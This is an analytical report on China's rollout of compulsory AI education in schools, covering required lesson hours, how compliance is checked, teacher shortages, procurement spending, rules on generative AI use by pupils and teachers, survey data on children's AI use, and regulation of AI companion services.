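Beijing's total is 96 lessons, at eight a year for twelve years. Guangdong's is about 114, from four years at six lessons, five at ten and two at about 20. At 40 to 45 minutes each, Beijing's 96 lessons take 64 to 72 hours, which is less than two working weeks for an adult.

Assuming 30 lessons a week and 40 weeks a year, a pupil would have 14,400 lessons over twelve years of school. AI would take up about 0.7% of them in Beijing, 0.8% in Guangdong and 0.4% in Shanghai. Even the mistaken figure of 360 would be only 2.5%. Beijing's share would still be below 1% with 26 or 34 lessons a week. A subject taught once a week throughout school would get 480 lessons, five times as many as AI gets in Beijing.

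This is enough time to teach the basic ideas, but it leaves little for the projects the curriculum's designers want. Training a model on photographs of one class and testing it on another could easily take four or five lessons, more than half of Beijing's yearly minimum.

Some schools teach far more AI than their province requires. Kelihua Middle School in Nanjing, the capital of Jiangsu, has taught AI to all its grade 7 pupils since September 2020, according to Ge and Li. They get one lesson a week, or 32 a year, while Jiangsu now requires 12. The school has taught more than 4,000 pupils, but it is not typical because it is one of the ministry's designated AI education bases.

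### What an hours rule can and cannot secure

A fixed number of lessons helps those who organise the teaching. Minhang could specify 30 lessons in a contract because the city's rule had set that number. A requirement for every school also reaches pupils whom a voluntary scheme might miss. At Nanjing's school for the deaf, deputy head Hua Yufeng is adapting the AI course by removing material that depends on sound, as Zou and Su (2026) reported in *当AI叩响课堂的门*.

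But a school can meet the required number of AI lessons without adding much teaching. Wang, Wang and Li (2026), in *新学期，南京娃的课表上新了！*, described how Nanjing schools planned to schedule AI lessons that autumn. Baochuan Primary School takes its AI lessons from information technology and practical activities, and labels them "information technology/AI" or "practical activities/AI" on the timetable. At another primary school, information technology teachers cover AI in at least four lessons a term, using units already in the textbooks for grades 3 to 6. Four a term adds up to the eight a year that the province requires, and some of those lessons would presumably have taken place anyway.

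Counting existing lessons toward AI teaching hours is acceptable in principle. Beijing and Guangdong explicitly allow schools to teach AI within other subjects, and a good textbook unit is still good when a new rule counts it. But it is hard to decide which lessons should count. Ge and Li describe a lesson at a rural primary school on "data and encoding", a topic from the grade 4 information technology standard, which the teacher presented as AI general education. The label is defensible because pupils need to understand data before they can understand machine learning, but the same reasoning would let a school count nearly any computing lesson.

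AI lessons are even harder to count when they are part of other subjects. In *Beijing makes AI education compulsory in public schools* (Zou, 2025), an interviewee named Pei described a programme in which grade 7 pupils study AI in a one-semester information technology course, while those in grades 8 and 9 learn about it through activities in other subjects, such as designing a study companion. If a pupil built a companion for history, the timetable could look the same whether they spent three lessons learning how it works or three lessons studying history with a chatbot open.

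Schools can also use AI lesson time for exam subjects. Shanghai's school calendar lets schools adjust the teaching time for local and school-designed courses, and AI Basics is a local course. A teacher could use this flexibility to combine two lessons for a practical project, but a school could also use it to teach mathematics in the AI slot in June and make up the AI lessons after the exams, when few pupils pay attention.

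Some remote schools have nobody to teach the course. Jiangsu will stream lessons to schools that cannot run it themselves, according to *江苏：启动全省中小学人工智能通识教育课全覆盖项目* (China Education News, 2026). This is much better than no lesson, and it lets a province announce full coverage quickly. But an hour of watching a streamed lesson counts the same as an hour in a Nanjing laboratory with a teacher and a robot dog. He Li acknowledged a similar problem in central Shanghai, where the course reaches everyone but the depth and breadth of children's contact with AI still differ greatly between schools and families.

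### Whether anyone checks

The claims of full compliance come mainly from officials and state media. At a ministry press conference in April 2026, Li Yi, the head of Beijing's education commission, said that the city's schools teach all eight class hours and teach them well. The report on his remarks, *北京:截至2025年底,各类学校人工智能应用覆盖率达87.7%* (Chen, 2026), gives a figure of 87.7% in its headline, but this refers to schools' use of AI applications, not to lessons about AI. Li is well placed to know what schools report to him, but he is also responsible for the result.

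When Jiangsu launched its programme on 18 August 2026, too few schools offered the course, and teachers and materials were in short supply, according to *今秋江苏中小学全面开设人工智能通识课* (2026), a report from the provincial newspaper Xinhua Daily. Seven weeks later, Ge and Li wrote in the same newspaper that lessons in every school and every class had become normal. Schools could have changed their timetables in that time, but it is much less likely that they had all begun to teach the course properly.

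Baochuan, one of the published examples, falls short of the provincial minimum. It promises at least six AI lessons a year in grades 1 and 2, while Ge and Li give the minimum for primary schools as eight. Two missing lessons matter little to a six-year-old, and the school may be following a district standard. But journalists chose it to show how well the policy was going, and their article praised it for applying the standard strictly.

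Officials have the means to check more thoroughly. Shanghai's rule provides for regular monitoring, and Guangzhou plans indicators for evaluating districts and schools. Minhang's new teaching platform must have accounts for at least 44,000 pupils and record how many take part in each activity. The district could use those records to see which grade 7 classes had stopped after ten lessons, but not whether the pupils had learned anything. Visiting a sample of schools unannounced and comparing timetables with pupils' exercise books would be a better test and would cost little.

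Local governments may be slow to publish such results. Shanghai's education plan has 14 main indicators for 2030, none of which is about AI. They include the share of pupils who meet the standard in reading and mathematics by the end of junior high, and the share in good physical condition. A district head therefore has more reason to fix weak mathematics scores than missing AI lessons.

### China and the United States

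Reuters says Beijing's push "far outpaces efforts in the West" and that the provincial plans show a degree of coordination "unseen elsewhere". Its evidence about the West covers only the United States. Citing Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, it reports that the country relies on decentralised, nonbinding guidance and has no dedicated funding or state-level teacher standards.

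The comparison with the United States is fair as a description of government rules. American states and school districts decide what schools teach, and federal law bars the Department of Education from prescribing a curriculum. President Trump's executive order of April 2025, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth*, therefore could not require schools to teach AI lessons. It set up a White House task force and a national competition for pupils, and directed the department to favour AI in existing grants for teacher training.

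States have the power to do so, but a binding state rule on AI does not have to cover lessons. Ohio, for example, required its public school districts to adopt a policy on the use of AI by July 2026, but a district can comply without teaching pupils how a model works.

By Reuters' count, more than half of China's provincial-level governments had no binding plan for AI education in November 2026, and the minimum over a school career ranges from 60 class hours in Shanghai to 132 in Jiangsu. The national effort is therefore less coordinated than some accounts suggest, and it is not unique. The United Arab Emirates introduced AI as a subject from kindergarten to grade 12 in its government schools in the 2025–26 school year.

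Rules are also a poor guide to how much individual pupils learn. A one-semester AI elective at an American high school, with five lessons a week for 18 weeks, provides 90 lessons, nearly as many as Beijing requires over twelve years. A student who takes it may well finish school knowing more about AI than most pupils in Beijing, but a classmate who doesn't may get no AI lessons at all. China's minimum hours would prevent that if schools really taught them.

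## Teachers, equipment and money

To give even eight AI lessons a year, a school needs a capable teacher, working computers and money for both. Teachers seem to be the hardest to find. Tianjin, a city of provincial rank near Beijing, began requiring 30 AI lessons a year in grades 4 and 8 in autumn 2025. When the city's education research academy surveyed primary and junior high schools there about the course, 74.9% named a shortage of teachers, making it the leading problem (Gao, 2025, *打造跨学科人工智能教育教师队伍*). Teachers also knew too little about AI and lacked systematic training.

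The percentage measures how common the complaint was, not how many posts were vacant. Tianjin has universities and technology companies to draw on, so the shortage is probably worse in most other places.

### Who teaches AI now

Nobody appears to have published a national count of AI teachers. A count would be hard to produce because many people who teach AI hold a post in another subject. Information technology teachers do much of the AI teaching, and in Tianjin a considerable share of AI teachers come from Chinese, mathematics, physics, science and practical activities.

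China would need roughly 62,000 full-time teachers to give all 187.3 million pupils in primary, junior high and regular senior high schools Beijing's minimum of eight AI lessons a year. This assumes classes of 40 pupils, which would need about 37 million lessons a year in total, and teachers who each give 15 lessons a week for 40 weeks. That is only about one teacher for every three schools, but small schools have too few AI lessons to justify hiring a specialist. A village primary school with six classes needs 48 a year, or 8% of a full-time teacher's work, so existing staff have to teach them.

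The education scholars Liu, Hao and Zhou (2026) argue in *中小学人工智能教育发展中的“破”与“立”* that most schools have not given AI a place in their organisation, so the subject has to depend on information technology or practical activities. They also report that schools lack dedicated funds, rewards for teachers who take on the work, and regular meetings where AI teachers can improve their lessons together. As a result, some schools reduce the subject to coding drills or operating equipment, and some places turn it into training for competitions. The paper gives no survey figures to support these judgements, but they are consistent with what Gao describes in Tianjin.

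### Where more teachers could come from

In the 2024 Notice, the Ministry of Education required local governments to include AI teacher training in their plans. It encouraged, but did not require, localities "with the necessary conditions" to hire specialists or retrain staff from other subjects to teach AI, and universities to create degrees in AI education.

Retraining existing teachers is the quickest way to staff AI courses, and Tianjin has a fairly detailed plan for it. Each school names one person to run the AI course and forms a team of information technology, mathematics and science teachers. The city supplies unit plans, slides, short videos, assessment tools and a standard five-step lesson: introduce a situation, let pupils explore it, explain the principle, apply it, and reflect. The city also trains a core group of "seed teachers", districts train everyone who teaches the course,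 and schools hold joint planning sessions.

According to Gao, who works at the academy behind the programme, teachers with no AI background can then handle the lessons easily. That is probably too optimistic about the third step. A teacher of Chinese can lead a good discussion about chatbots but still be unable to tell a pupil why the class's model keeps confusing cats with foxes. Tianjin's next idea is to have one AI specialist lead several teachers from other subjects. This would help with such questions, especially if small schools could share the specialist.

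Schools can also use part-time teachers. Beijing has set up city and district teams of lecturers from universities, research institutes and technology companies who give lessons in schools, according to the People's Daily article *人工智能进课堂，如何学得更好* (Wu Yue, 2026). Beijing has plenty of these specialists, but a poor county in Gansu has few. Visiting experts also tend to give one memorable lesson and leave, and their technical knowledge is little help in managing a class of forty 12-year-olds.

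China's first undergraduate programme in AI education started at Beijing Normal University in autumn 2026, according to a China Education News report cited by the columnist Ma (2026) in *巨变落地，AI加速走进中小学，挑战来了*. A Chinese bachelor's degree normally takes four years, so the first students will not graduate until 2030, the year of the ministry's target. If other universities start similar programmes, their students will graduate after 2030.

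In the 2026 Action Plan, the Ministry of Education and four other bodies also promised to add AI to the teacher qualification exams and to university courses for future teachers. This will reach new teachers of every subject, which is useful because any of them may have to teach AI, though a few exam questions won't make a mathematics teacher an AI specialist. It does little for teachers already in post, who presumably won't have to retake the exams.

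The planned standards for teachers' AI literacy could matter more, depending on what they cover. The ministry already has a standard for teachers' digital literacy that includes AI. If the new standards mainly describe how to use AI in one's own subject, all of a school's teachers could meet them even if none could explain how a model learns. To recruit teachers for AI lessons, local governments need a separate description of that job.

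AI tools may also let existing staff do more. Dong Yue, who teaches programming at Beijing No. 35 High School, used to check pupils' code line by line and now has an AI agent do the first check, according to Xinhua's *China's AI classroom revolution takes root* (2026). She spends the time saved on planning and on helping individual pupils. Unlike Dong, a teacher who can't read code couldn't tell when the agent was wrong and would have to trust it.

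### How much training teachers get

The official training figures are very large, but most cover far more than teaching AI.

| Programme | Reported reach | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday training for teachers at all levels, six rounds since 2022 | 83.84 million enrolments | May 2025 |
| AI courses for school heads, school party secretaries and local education chiefs | 250,000 people | August 2026 |
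| AI literacy courses for teachers in central and western China | More than 310,000 people | August 2026 |

The first row comes from the Ministry of Education's white paper *中国智慧教育白皮书* (2025) and the other two from Wu Yue. The 83.84 million is the total attendance over six holiday rounds, about 14 million a round, so a teacher who attended all six is counted six times. The training is mostly general, though the summer 2026 programme included sessions on the history of AI and on teaching an AI general education course.

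The 310,000 teachers in central and western China are the most relevant group, since their regions are generally poorer. That many places would have been enough to train one or two teachers in every school in the country. Wu Yue doesn't say how long the courses lasted or whether anyone checked that the participants could teach an AI lesson afterwards.

Assessments of teachers have so far mainly measured how they use AI. *More educators embrace AI as a teaching aid* (Zou, 2026) describes an assessment of 530,000 primary and secondary teachers in 19 provincial-level regions. Of these teachers, 14.77% used AI tools every day and only 3.41% had never used them. About a third used AI only for simple help, and around 10% used it to develop new ways of teaching.

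Nearly all teachers in the sample have at least tried AI, which should make retraining easier. But a history teacher who asks a chatbot for quiz questions every morning counts as a daily user even if she can't explain what training data is. At the same conference, Zhao Yixin, a senior executive at the technology company Huawei, complained that pupils are using AI while many teachers still explain it with slides. Huawei has a commercial interest in saying so, because it sells an alternative to the slides, but the complaint is plausible.

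### Sharing what the best schools have

The government can't put a specialist in every school soon, so it relies heavily on shared teaching resources. The largest source is the national platform, whose section for primary and secondary schools had 119 AI lessons in May 2025. Spread evenly, that is about ten per grade, which would meet Beijing's yearly minimum but not Jiangsu's for junior or senior high.

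By August 2026 the platform had more than 1,000 AI courses, which Wu Yue cites as a way for rural and remote schools to teach AI. But those courses cover all stages of education. Besides the 119 school lessons, the ministry's white paper lists 482 AI courses for vocational colleges, more than 100 for universities and 133 short video courses for the general public. If the mix is still similar, most of the 1,000 are not meant for schoolchildren.

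The ministry has also designated some schools as AI education bases, which are supposed to develop courses and methods for other schools to copy. The first batch had 184 schools, fewer than one in a thousand, so they can help the rest only through what they publish or the teachers they train. The 2024 Notice requires the bases to send materials to the national platform regularly. Materials developed at a school with keen staff and good laboratories may need a lot of rewriting for schools that have neither.

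The ministry wants universities, research institutes and technology companies to open their laboratories to pupils and help build new ones in schools. It also tells schools to share rooms and use AI centres off campus. Shandong, a large eastern province, is building regional AI experience centres and has a programme for its weaker districts and schools. A visit to a centre can be a highlight of the school year, but pupils who live two hours away by bus will not go often.

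Much of the curriculum needs no special laboratory. A class can label photographs, train a small model and test it on ordinary computers, and under the 2024 Notice, local governments are to start with the equipment schools already have. But schools have reasons beyond the curriculum to build something grander. The first goal listed in an undated AI classroom plan from a Beijing Normal University centre, *信息科技与人工智能学科教室建设内容及实施方案*, is to display the school's distinctive teaching and its standing. The plan combines hardware, a software platform and courses with teacher training, which the rural pilot schools of the early 2000s had to pay for themselves.

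Urban and rural schools must also form pairs and share teaching experience. Beijing pairs city schools with those in its outer suburbs, and the ministry wants local governments to offer money and preferential policies to encourage AI teachers to move. An experienced teacher who visits every week could help a rural school more than a library of videos. But the ministry did not say how much help partner schools must give, so a pair may share a specialist all year or exchange only one visit.

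China now has a national alliance for AI education in schools, with a network across seven regions, according to a January 2026 digest from Shandong's education research institute, *教育改革资讯*.

### What the spending figures mean

For *Inside China's drive to build an AI-native generation*, Reuters examined more than 100 government procurement documents and found that authorities had committed at least $31 million over the previous year to AI equipment, training and platforms for schools. That is about 16 cents for each of China's 198.5 million pupils.

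The true figure is almost certainly much higher. The spending is scattered across thousands of local budgets, and no official body adds it up. The documents Reuters found averaged at most about $310,000 each. China has more than 2,800 county-level governments, and if each had signed one contract of that size, the total would be close to $900 million, or about $4.40 a pupil. The contracts Reuters found may be unusually large, so this is not an estimate, but it gives an idea of how much a sample of a hundred or so could miss.

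Procurement records also leave out some of the main costs. If a school gives a mathematics teacher two hours a week for AI, the cost is part of the salary bill. The records omit donated equipment, free software and anything private schools buy with their fees.

The $31 million is a minimum for all spending on AI in schools, which can include platforms that use AI only to teach other subjects, such as algebra. Reuters doesn't separate this from spending on lessons about AI, so the 16 cents could overstate the amount in the documents for AI lessons, even though it understates AI spending as a whole.

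Reuters also cites an estimate from the consultancy iResearch, which put spending on education digitalisation in 2025 at just under $83 billion, more than 2,600 times the partial count of AI purchases for schools. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the iResearch estimate is for a different period and covers digitalisation of every kind, which can include networks, computers and administrative software unrelated to AI.

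iResearch's other figure is even easier to misread. Generative AI projects made up 46% of AI education procurement, which is not 46% of the $83 billion. Someone who multiplied the two would get $38 billion of generative AI spending, but neither number supports that. To use the 46%, one would need to know the total for AI procurement, and Reuters doesn't give it.

Local governments and schools are responsible for funding AI lessons, and the five bodies behind the 2026 plan want universities, companies and the rest of society to contribute as well. This suits places that attract companies and universities. Liu, Hao and Zhou recommend that provincial governments take the lead in finding new sources of money and spreading the benefits, which would help poor counties more than asking each to find its own sponsor.

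### The companies that supply schools

Some of China's largest technology companies provide AI tools and help train teachers. Huawei has built a practice platform where teachers learn to use AI, and it works with Zhejiang Normal University to add AI literacy to the training of future teachers. Alibaba gives pupils access to AI tools through its Cloud for Youth Programme and its open-source models. Funan County Qinqing High School, the rural school in Anhui that Reuters visited, builds its lessons with models from Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI.

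The speech and AI company iFlytek sells its assistant, Sparklight, to teachers' employers as a way to save time on lesson planning, assessment, messages to parents and paperwork. Co-founder Nie Xiaolin told Xinhua that in trials it saved each teacher four to seven hours a week (*China pioneers AI-driven education as world seeks new schooling models*, 2026). Saving even one hour a week would give a teacher 40 hours a year to prepare eight AI lessons. But the four-to-seven-hour figure is the company's own, and Xinhua doesn't report how many teachers took part or how the time saved was measured.

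These companies win contracts and can also gain future users, since a pupil who learns to build with one company's tools will probably use them again at university or at work. Suppliers can also become hard to replace. Xinhua reported in July 2026 that AI platforms still have trouble sharing data in some areas. A school with several years of lesson plans and pupils' work in one system would hesitate to switch, even to a better or cheaper rival.

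Schools benefit too, because companies have engineers and equipment that education bureaus could not easily afford. But a supplier's training may only teach people to operate its product. Local governments could limit this risk with contracts that require general AI lessons and let schools move their data to other suppliers. Buying technology may not be enough, however. Ted Mo Chen of ClassIn, a company that sells to schools, told Reuters that few of the schools he had visited had integrated AI into the curriculum effectively.

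### A boarding school in Beijing and a school in Ningxia

Beijing New Talent Academy, the $39,000-a-year boarding school in the Reuters investigation, has resources that other schools lack. It has more than 2,000 pupils on a 12-hectare campus, flight simulators, and its own curriculum in AI, robotics and programming. The school has also developed a classroom AI model that borrows features from popular Chinese systems. One 13-year-old pupil, Peng Gaodi, has used AI to build more than 200 apps, including one for handing in homework, and pitches his ideas to real investors.

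If every pupil paid the full fee, the academy would take in about $78 million a year, two and a half times the value of the public contracts Reuters could trace nationwide. The fees also pay for food, beds and every other subject, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But the fees let the academy hire staff to write an AI curriculum, while a county school waits for materials to appear on the national platform.

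Pupils in poorer regions can do similar work when they have the resources. At Kangle Yanbao School in Zhongwei, a city in the north-western region of Ningxia, children made a catapult that uses AI, wrote programs for ultrasonic sensors and came first in a regional robotics contest, according to Xinhua's *From sand to sensors* (2026). They did so through a technology initiative aimed at narrowing the rural education gap. Xinhua chose a success story, so readers can learn little from it about nearby schools, which may have no such initiative.

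The government says that by the end of 2020 it had connected every school to the internet, using satellite links for some on islands, in deserts and on high plateaus. But a school with only one slow line in the headteacher's office would count as connected. Connection speeds and the number of working computers matter more when 40 children try to train a model at once, and the ministry's white paper gives no figures for either in rural schools.

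The ministry admits that staffing is a weaker point. The white paper refers to a "structural" shortage of teachers in rural schools, which usually means that a school has enough teachers overall but none for certain subjects. Adding AI to the curriculum makes this worse because few teachers there have studied it.

### Whether online lessons close the gap

Officials say that shared online resources narrow these differences, and they have a good case. Once a skilled teacher has recorded a lesson, a thousand other schools can use it at almost no extra cost, and every school now has some kind of internet connection. In the assessment of 530,000 teachers, urban and rural teachers differed by less than five percentage points on 13 indicators.

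That result is encouraging, but it concerns teachers' digital skills, so it can't show that rural pupils get equally good AI lessons. Zou's article says the gap is narrowing but gives no earlier figures. It also mentions a larger difference between regions. More than 90% of teachers in eastern China had a positive attitude to AI, compared with more than 70% in central and western regions. A village school in rich Zhejiang may be better off than a town school in Gansu, which a simple urban-rural comparison would hide.

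Recorded lessons also replace only explanation, the part of teaching that is easiest to copy. A video can explain training data as well in a mountain village as in Shanghai, but it takes a teacher to notice that a pupil has trained her model only on pictures of dogs indoors and ask what will happen outside. Rich schools can use the same free resources and add their own specialists and equipment. The platform can therefore improve the country's worst lessons without much narrowing the gap between them and those at New Talent Academy.

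Live online teaching looks more promising. In one scheme, university staff and students use materials from the national platform to help rural schools teach the subjects the state requires. By May 2025 it had delivered more than 10,000 hours of lessons to 252 schools, or about 40 hours each. A six-class primary school would need 32 hours a year to meet Beijing's AI minimum, so a similar scheme for AI could give small schools a teacher who answers questions. But reaching the country's 42,300 teaching points alone would mean working with nearly 170 times as many places as the current scheme does.

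## Rules on generative AI and lessons taught by it

A school short of teachers can go beyond recorded or streamed lessons and have AI write the lessons and respond to pupils. The Ministry of Education's teaching guidance committee set limits on such uses on 12 May 2025, when it released a second guide alongside the General Education Guide. The Chinese Ministry of Education's *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2025) (the "Generative AI Use Guide" or "Use Guide") covers how people in schools may use generative AI in any subject.

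### What pupils and teachers may do

The committee prohibits some uses outright and only tells people to avoid others. The table follows the wording of the Georgetown translation.

| User | May | Prohibited | Should avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary pupils | Use AI in class with a teacher | Open-ended content generation on their own | – |
| Junior high pupils | Analyse the logic of AI output, "to a moderate extent" | – | – |
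| Senior high pupils | Explore how the technology works | – | – |
| All pupils | Use AI study partners, reading tools and simulations | Cheating with AI | Copying AI output into homework, using AI in tests, entering personal information |
| Teachers | Plan lessons, create exercises, get help with marking homework | Replacing their own teaching with AI, answering pupils' questions directly with it, entering personal information or exam questions | Judging pupils directly by AI output |
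| Parents | Use AI to support learning at home | – | Entering sensitive family information, neglecting children's emotional needs |

The committee did not define "open-ended" or "on their own". A chatbot that will write anything on request must count as open-ended. A picture-book program in which a child talks to a folk-tale character presumably does not, because the committee recommends such programs for younger pupils. The Pinggu lesson in which children turned sentences about a kitten into pictures would also be acceptable, since a teacher ran it. Zou (2025) reported in *Guideline to regulate use of artificial intelligence in schools* that a committee official said the limits should keep use appropriate to pupils' ages and stop younger ones from becoming too dependent on AI.

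Older pupils have more freedom. A junior high class might ask a chatbot why a dynasty fell, then underline each unsupported claim in the answer. A senior high class could change the examples given to a model and see how its answers change.

The rules for teachers are stricter. A 16-year-old may ask an AI study partner a chemistry question, but if she asks her teacher, the teacher may not just read out a chatbot's answer. This makes some sense, since a teacher should be working out what the pupil has misunderstood, but it is a little odd because the pupil could get the same explanation from the AI herself.

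Press reports overstated how firm some of the limits are. Zou wrote that the guideline strictly prohibits using AI directly to evaluate pupils, but in the translation teachers "shall avoid" this. The strict prohibition covers personal information and exam questions.

### Approved tools and an advisory guide

The committee wants local education departments to keep a "dynamic" whitelist of the generative AI tools that schools may use, and to update it as tools change. Schools could not use a new chatbot until their local department added it to the list.

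The Use Guide contains no criteria for approving tools and does not specify who should test them or how often. This matters because AI products change quickly. If a district approves a chatbot in September and the company replaces the underlying model in November, the chatbot stays on the approved list even though officials have never tested the version pupils are using.

Putting a tool on a whitelist also does not permit every use of it. A district might list a chatbot for lesson planning, but a ten-year-old still could not use it alone. The list applies only to schools, so it does not restrict what children use on their phones at home.

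The committee advises on teaching and does not make law. Its Use Guide has no penalties and no procedure for inspections or complaints. The limits become enforceable when a local education department writes them into its own policy, as the committee asks, or when a headteacher adds them to the staff rules. Elsewhere, a teacher who lets a chatbot answer her class's questions has ignored official advice, but probably no one would punish her under the Use Guide alone.

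### What the 2026 Action Plan promotes

Eleven months later, the Ministry of Education and four other bodies issued the 2026 Action Plan, which promotes several things the committee had restricted. The five bodies called for "intelligent grading, question answering, and tutoring", AI learning companions, a digital record for each pupil, and AI that creates and marks exams. They promised to keep improving the General Education Guide but did not mention the Use Guide.

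Grading is the easiest conflict to resolve, because the committee allows AI to check homework and write diagnostic reports and objects only to treating the output as the final judgement. A school can therefore let AI suggest a mark and have the teacher decide. Beijing No. 13 Secondary School takes a similar approach to exercises. According to Xinhua, the school's AI agent analyses several weeks of each pupil's classroom participation, homework and quiz results, then generates questions at different levels, which teachers review and revise before using them.

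A teacher who reads all 45 essays as carefully as before saves very little time. If she glances at each one and accepts the AI's suggested mark, she saves an evening but lets AI evaluate her pupils, and nobody could tell from the mark book which she had done.

The rules on answering questions are harder to reconcile. The ban on teachers using AI "directly" to answer questions could mean that a teacher must check the answer and take responsibility for it. But the committee also recommends AI "digital teachers" that answer pupils' questions in regions short of staff, provided that they flag complex problems for a person to handle. In effect, the rule is loosest in the schools with the fewest people to catch the AI's mistakes. The committee probably thought an imperfect answer was better than none. That view is defensible, but it makes checking more important there.

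The two documents conflict most over personal data. The committee strictly prohibits teachers from entering personal information into AI tools and makes no exception for approved ones. But a digital record is useless unless it contains information about a particular child, and the agent at No. 13 Secondary School needs the same kind of information. Schools could replace names with codes and keep the key outside the AI system. They could also read the ban as applying only to public chatbots, which would be sensible, but the committee did not write that. The documents also conflict over exams, because teachers may not put exam questions into AI tools, while the five bodies want AI to produce the papers.

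The committee tells schools to set up a procedure for admitting generative AI, routinely supervise its use, vary the rules by age and avoid "one-size-fits-all" management. It also wants more human review when AI helps with assessment. The five bodies want people and AI to work together, and promise security standards and clearer rules for AI products entering schools. Neither document sets out a specific procedure, such as having a teacher re-mark one in ten papers and dropping the AI system if it gets too many marks wrong.

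Where the conflict remains, schools will probably follow the 2026 Action Plan. It is newer, has the backing of five central bodies, and, according to Xinhua, marks a shift from isolated trials to system-wide deployment. Local officials can also easily report that, for example, 200 schools now have AI marking, but they get little credit when teachers check the marks.

### How many children already use AI

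More than 60% of some 8,500 pupils surveyed by the China Youth and Children Research Center had used AI. A team led by Sun Hongyan ran the survey between June and August 2025 in seven regions, including Beijing, Guangdong and Henan. Nearly one in five pupils used AI regularly, according to Zou (2026), in *Large number of Chinese students using AI tools, nationwide survey finds*. Sun said the share who had ever used AI was below 20% only a few years earlier.

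Zou gives the following figures for what respondents used AI for:

| Use | Share |
|---|---|
| Homework, such as finding information or ideas | 71% |
| Learning about culture, or creative work such as drawing and poetry | More than 40% |
| Chatting or sharing feelings | More than 35% |
| Entertainment | About 32% |

Zou describes the 71% as a share of "respondents", but that would mean more pupils had used AI for homework than had used it at all. The percentages are almost certainly shares of the pupils who had used AI. If so, about 43% of all pupils surveyed had used it for homework. This includes searching for information, so the figure does not measure cheating.

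The sample is large, but Zou does not explain how the center chose the schools, and seven regions may not represent the whole country. The survey also began only weeks after the committee released the Use Guide, so it can serve as a baseline for judging the limits later but cannot show whether they work.

Zou gives no percentages by age, and Sun said only that AI had reached the lower primary grades, which she had not expected. Enrolment figures give a rough minimum for primary pupils, who make up about 54% of all pupils in primary, junior high and regular senior high schools. If the sample had the same mix and every secondary pupil had used AI, about a quarter of primary pupils must have used it too for the total to reach 60%. The real share is probably higher, because some secondary pupils will not have tried it.

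Some of that quarter of primary pupils will not have broken the age limit, because they used AI with a teacher or used a tool that was not open-ended. But Xinhua's *Chinese schools embrace AI tools, with caveats* (2026) begins with Mo Ziqing, a sixth-grader in Shenyang who uses the chatbot Doubao for hard maths problems. She says she mainly does the work herself and uses AI to check mistakes. If she does this alone, she is doing what the committee prohibits at her age, yet the state news agency presents her as a sensible user. Using AI this way may well be good for her, but a rule based on school stage applies equally to her and to a classmate who copies the answers.

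Yu Dongdong, a Beijing mother, told Zou in 2025 that her son, also in grade 6, had begun using Doubao to write essays so polished that they frightened her a little. She now has him write the essay first, then compare it with an AI version and learn from the differences. Sun suggests other rules for families and schools, such as having pupils mark which steps of their homework AI helped with and setting aside study time without AI.

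Rural pupils were more likely than others to use AI to complete homework, or even to write whole assignments, and less likely to use it for creative work. Sun says this is because many have no parents at home to guide them and rural teachers know less about AI. At Miaoxi Primary School in rural Hunan, headmaster Ning Dan said most of his pupils look up answers to hard homework problems, many of them on their grandparents' phones because their parents work in distant cities.

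Attitudes differed less, with 20.5% of all pupils and 22.8% of rural pupils saying they wanted to rely on AI for thinking instead of using their own minds. A gap of 2.3 percentage points is no reason to treat dependence as a mainly rural problem. Their uses of AI are more worrying, since a child who has it write her essays gets less practice at writing than one who uses it to illustrate them.

### National rules for companies

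Schools can't do much about children using chatbots on a grandparent's phone, but the companies that run the chatbots might be able to. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and four other government bodies issued rules for AI companions that took effect on 15 July. The rules cover services that offer "sustained emotional interaction" and exclude education, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). Companies must send reminders to users who stay on for more than two hours and step in when someone shows signs of dependence or extreme distress. They may not provide minors with virtual romantic partners or relatives, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026).

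The regulator then drafted broader State Council provisions on minors' internet use and invited comments from 18 September to 17 October 2026. Companies would have to be able to identify minors and could not use algorithms that encourage emotional dependence or addiction. Children under 16 could use online video, games and social networking only through a restricted "minor mode". Legal Daily's summary of the draft does not list general-purpose chatbots among these services, though the list ends with "etc.".

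With the Use Guide, China would have four age cutoffs. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, which covers an earlier version of the companion rules, explains the two from existing law.

| Who | Limit | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Grades 1–6, usually up to age 12 | No open-ended AI generation on their own | Advisory guide |
| Under 14 | A guardian must consent to the processing of personal information | Law |
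| Under 16 | Video, games and social networks only in minor mode | Draft of September 2026 |
| Under 18, the legal definition of a minor | No virtual partners or relatives | In force since July 2026 |

These rules address a real problem. In Sun's survey, 46.4% of pupils said they would rather talk to AI than to real people when upset. But the rules do little to stop pupils from copying homework. A pupil who copies ten answers from a chatbot in 15 minutes has formed no emotional attachment and hasn't used it long enough to trigger the two-hour reminder. If he uses his grandmother's account, the company may also mistake him for an adult.

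It is unclear whether the companion rules cover AI that gives pupils emotional support. The committee lets pupils confide in an AI assistant about worries such as study stress, under the guidance of teachers and parents. An assistant that comforts the same child every evening might count as an educational service, which the companion rules exclude, or as a provider of sustained emotional interaction, which they cover, so a school should find out which it is before buying one.

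### A rural high school taught by AI

Funan County Qinqing High School in Anhui, introduced at the start through *Inside China's drive to build an AI-native generation*, has gone much further than having AI check homework. Its 4,000 pupils learn their core subjects this way:

1. The school uses commercial AI models to generate text, pictures, videos and interactive lessons.
2. Each pupil follows a personalised lesson on a tablet.
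3. When a pupil gets stuck, an AI agent asks questions instead of giving the answer.
4. Pupils also do projects in small groups, which the school added so that they would interact more.

The third step is the most promising part of the design. If a pupil cannot factorise x² + 5x + 6, she can copy (x + 2)(x + 3) from a chatbot that gives answers. An agent of the kind the school describes might instead prompt her to find for herself two numbers that multiply to 6 and add up to 5. Headmaster Yang Tianliang told Reuters that an agent also "never makes a student feel stupid for asking a basic question". That is an advantage for a shy pupil in a large class, but the agent helps only if she does not get the answer from Doubao on a phone.

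Whether the school complies with the Use Guide depends on what its teachers do. The committee allows digital teachers where staff are scarce but forbids teachers to let AI replace their teaching. Qinqing has a good case if its teachers check the generated lessons, watch each pupil's progress and take over when the agent fails, but not if they mainly keep order while pupils look at tablets. Reuters does not describe the teachers' role or say who checks the lessons for errors. The question also matters beyond the county, as Yang estimated that at least 200 other Chinese schools were trying similar systems.

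Yang credited the approach with helping to raise the school's university admission rate from below 60% to 90% in recent years. Reuters could not verify the figures. Even if they are right, they do not show that AI caused the rise.

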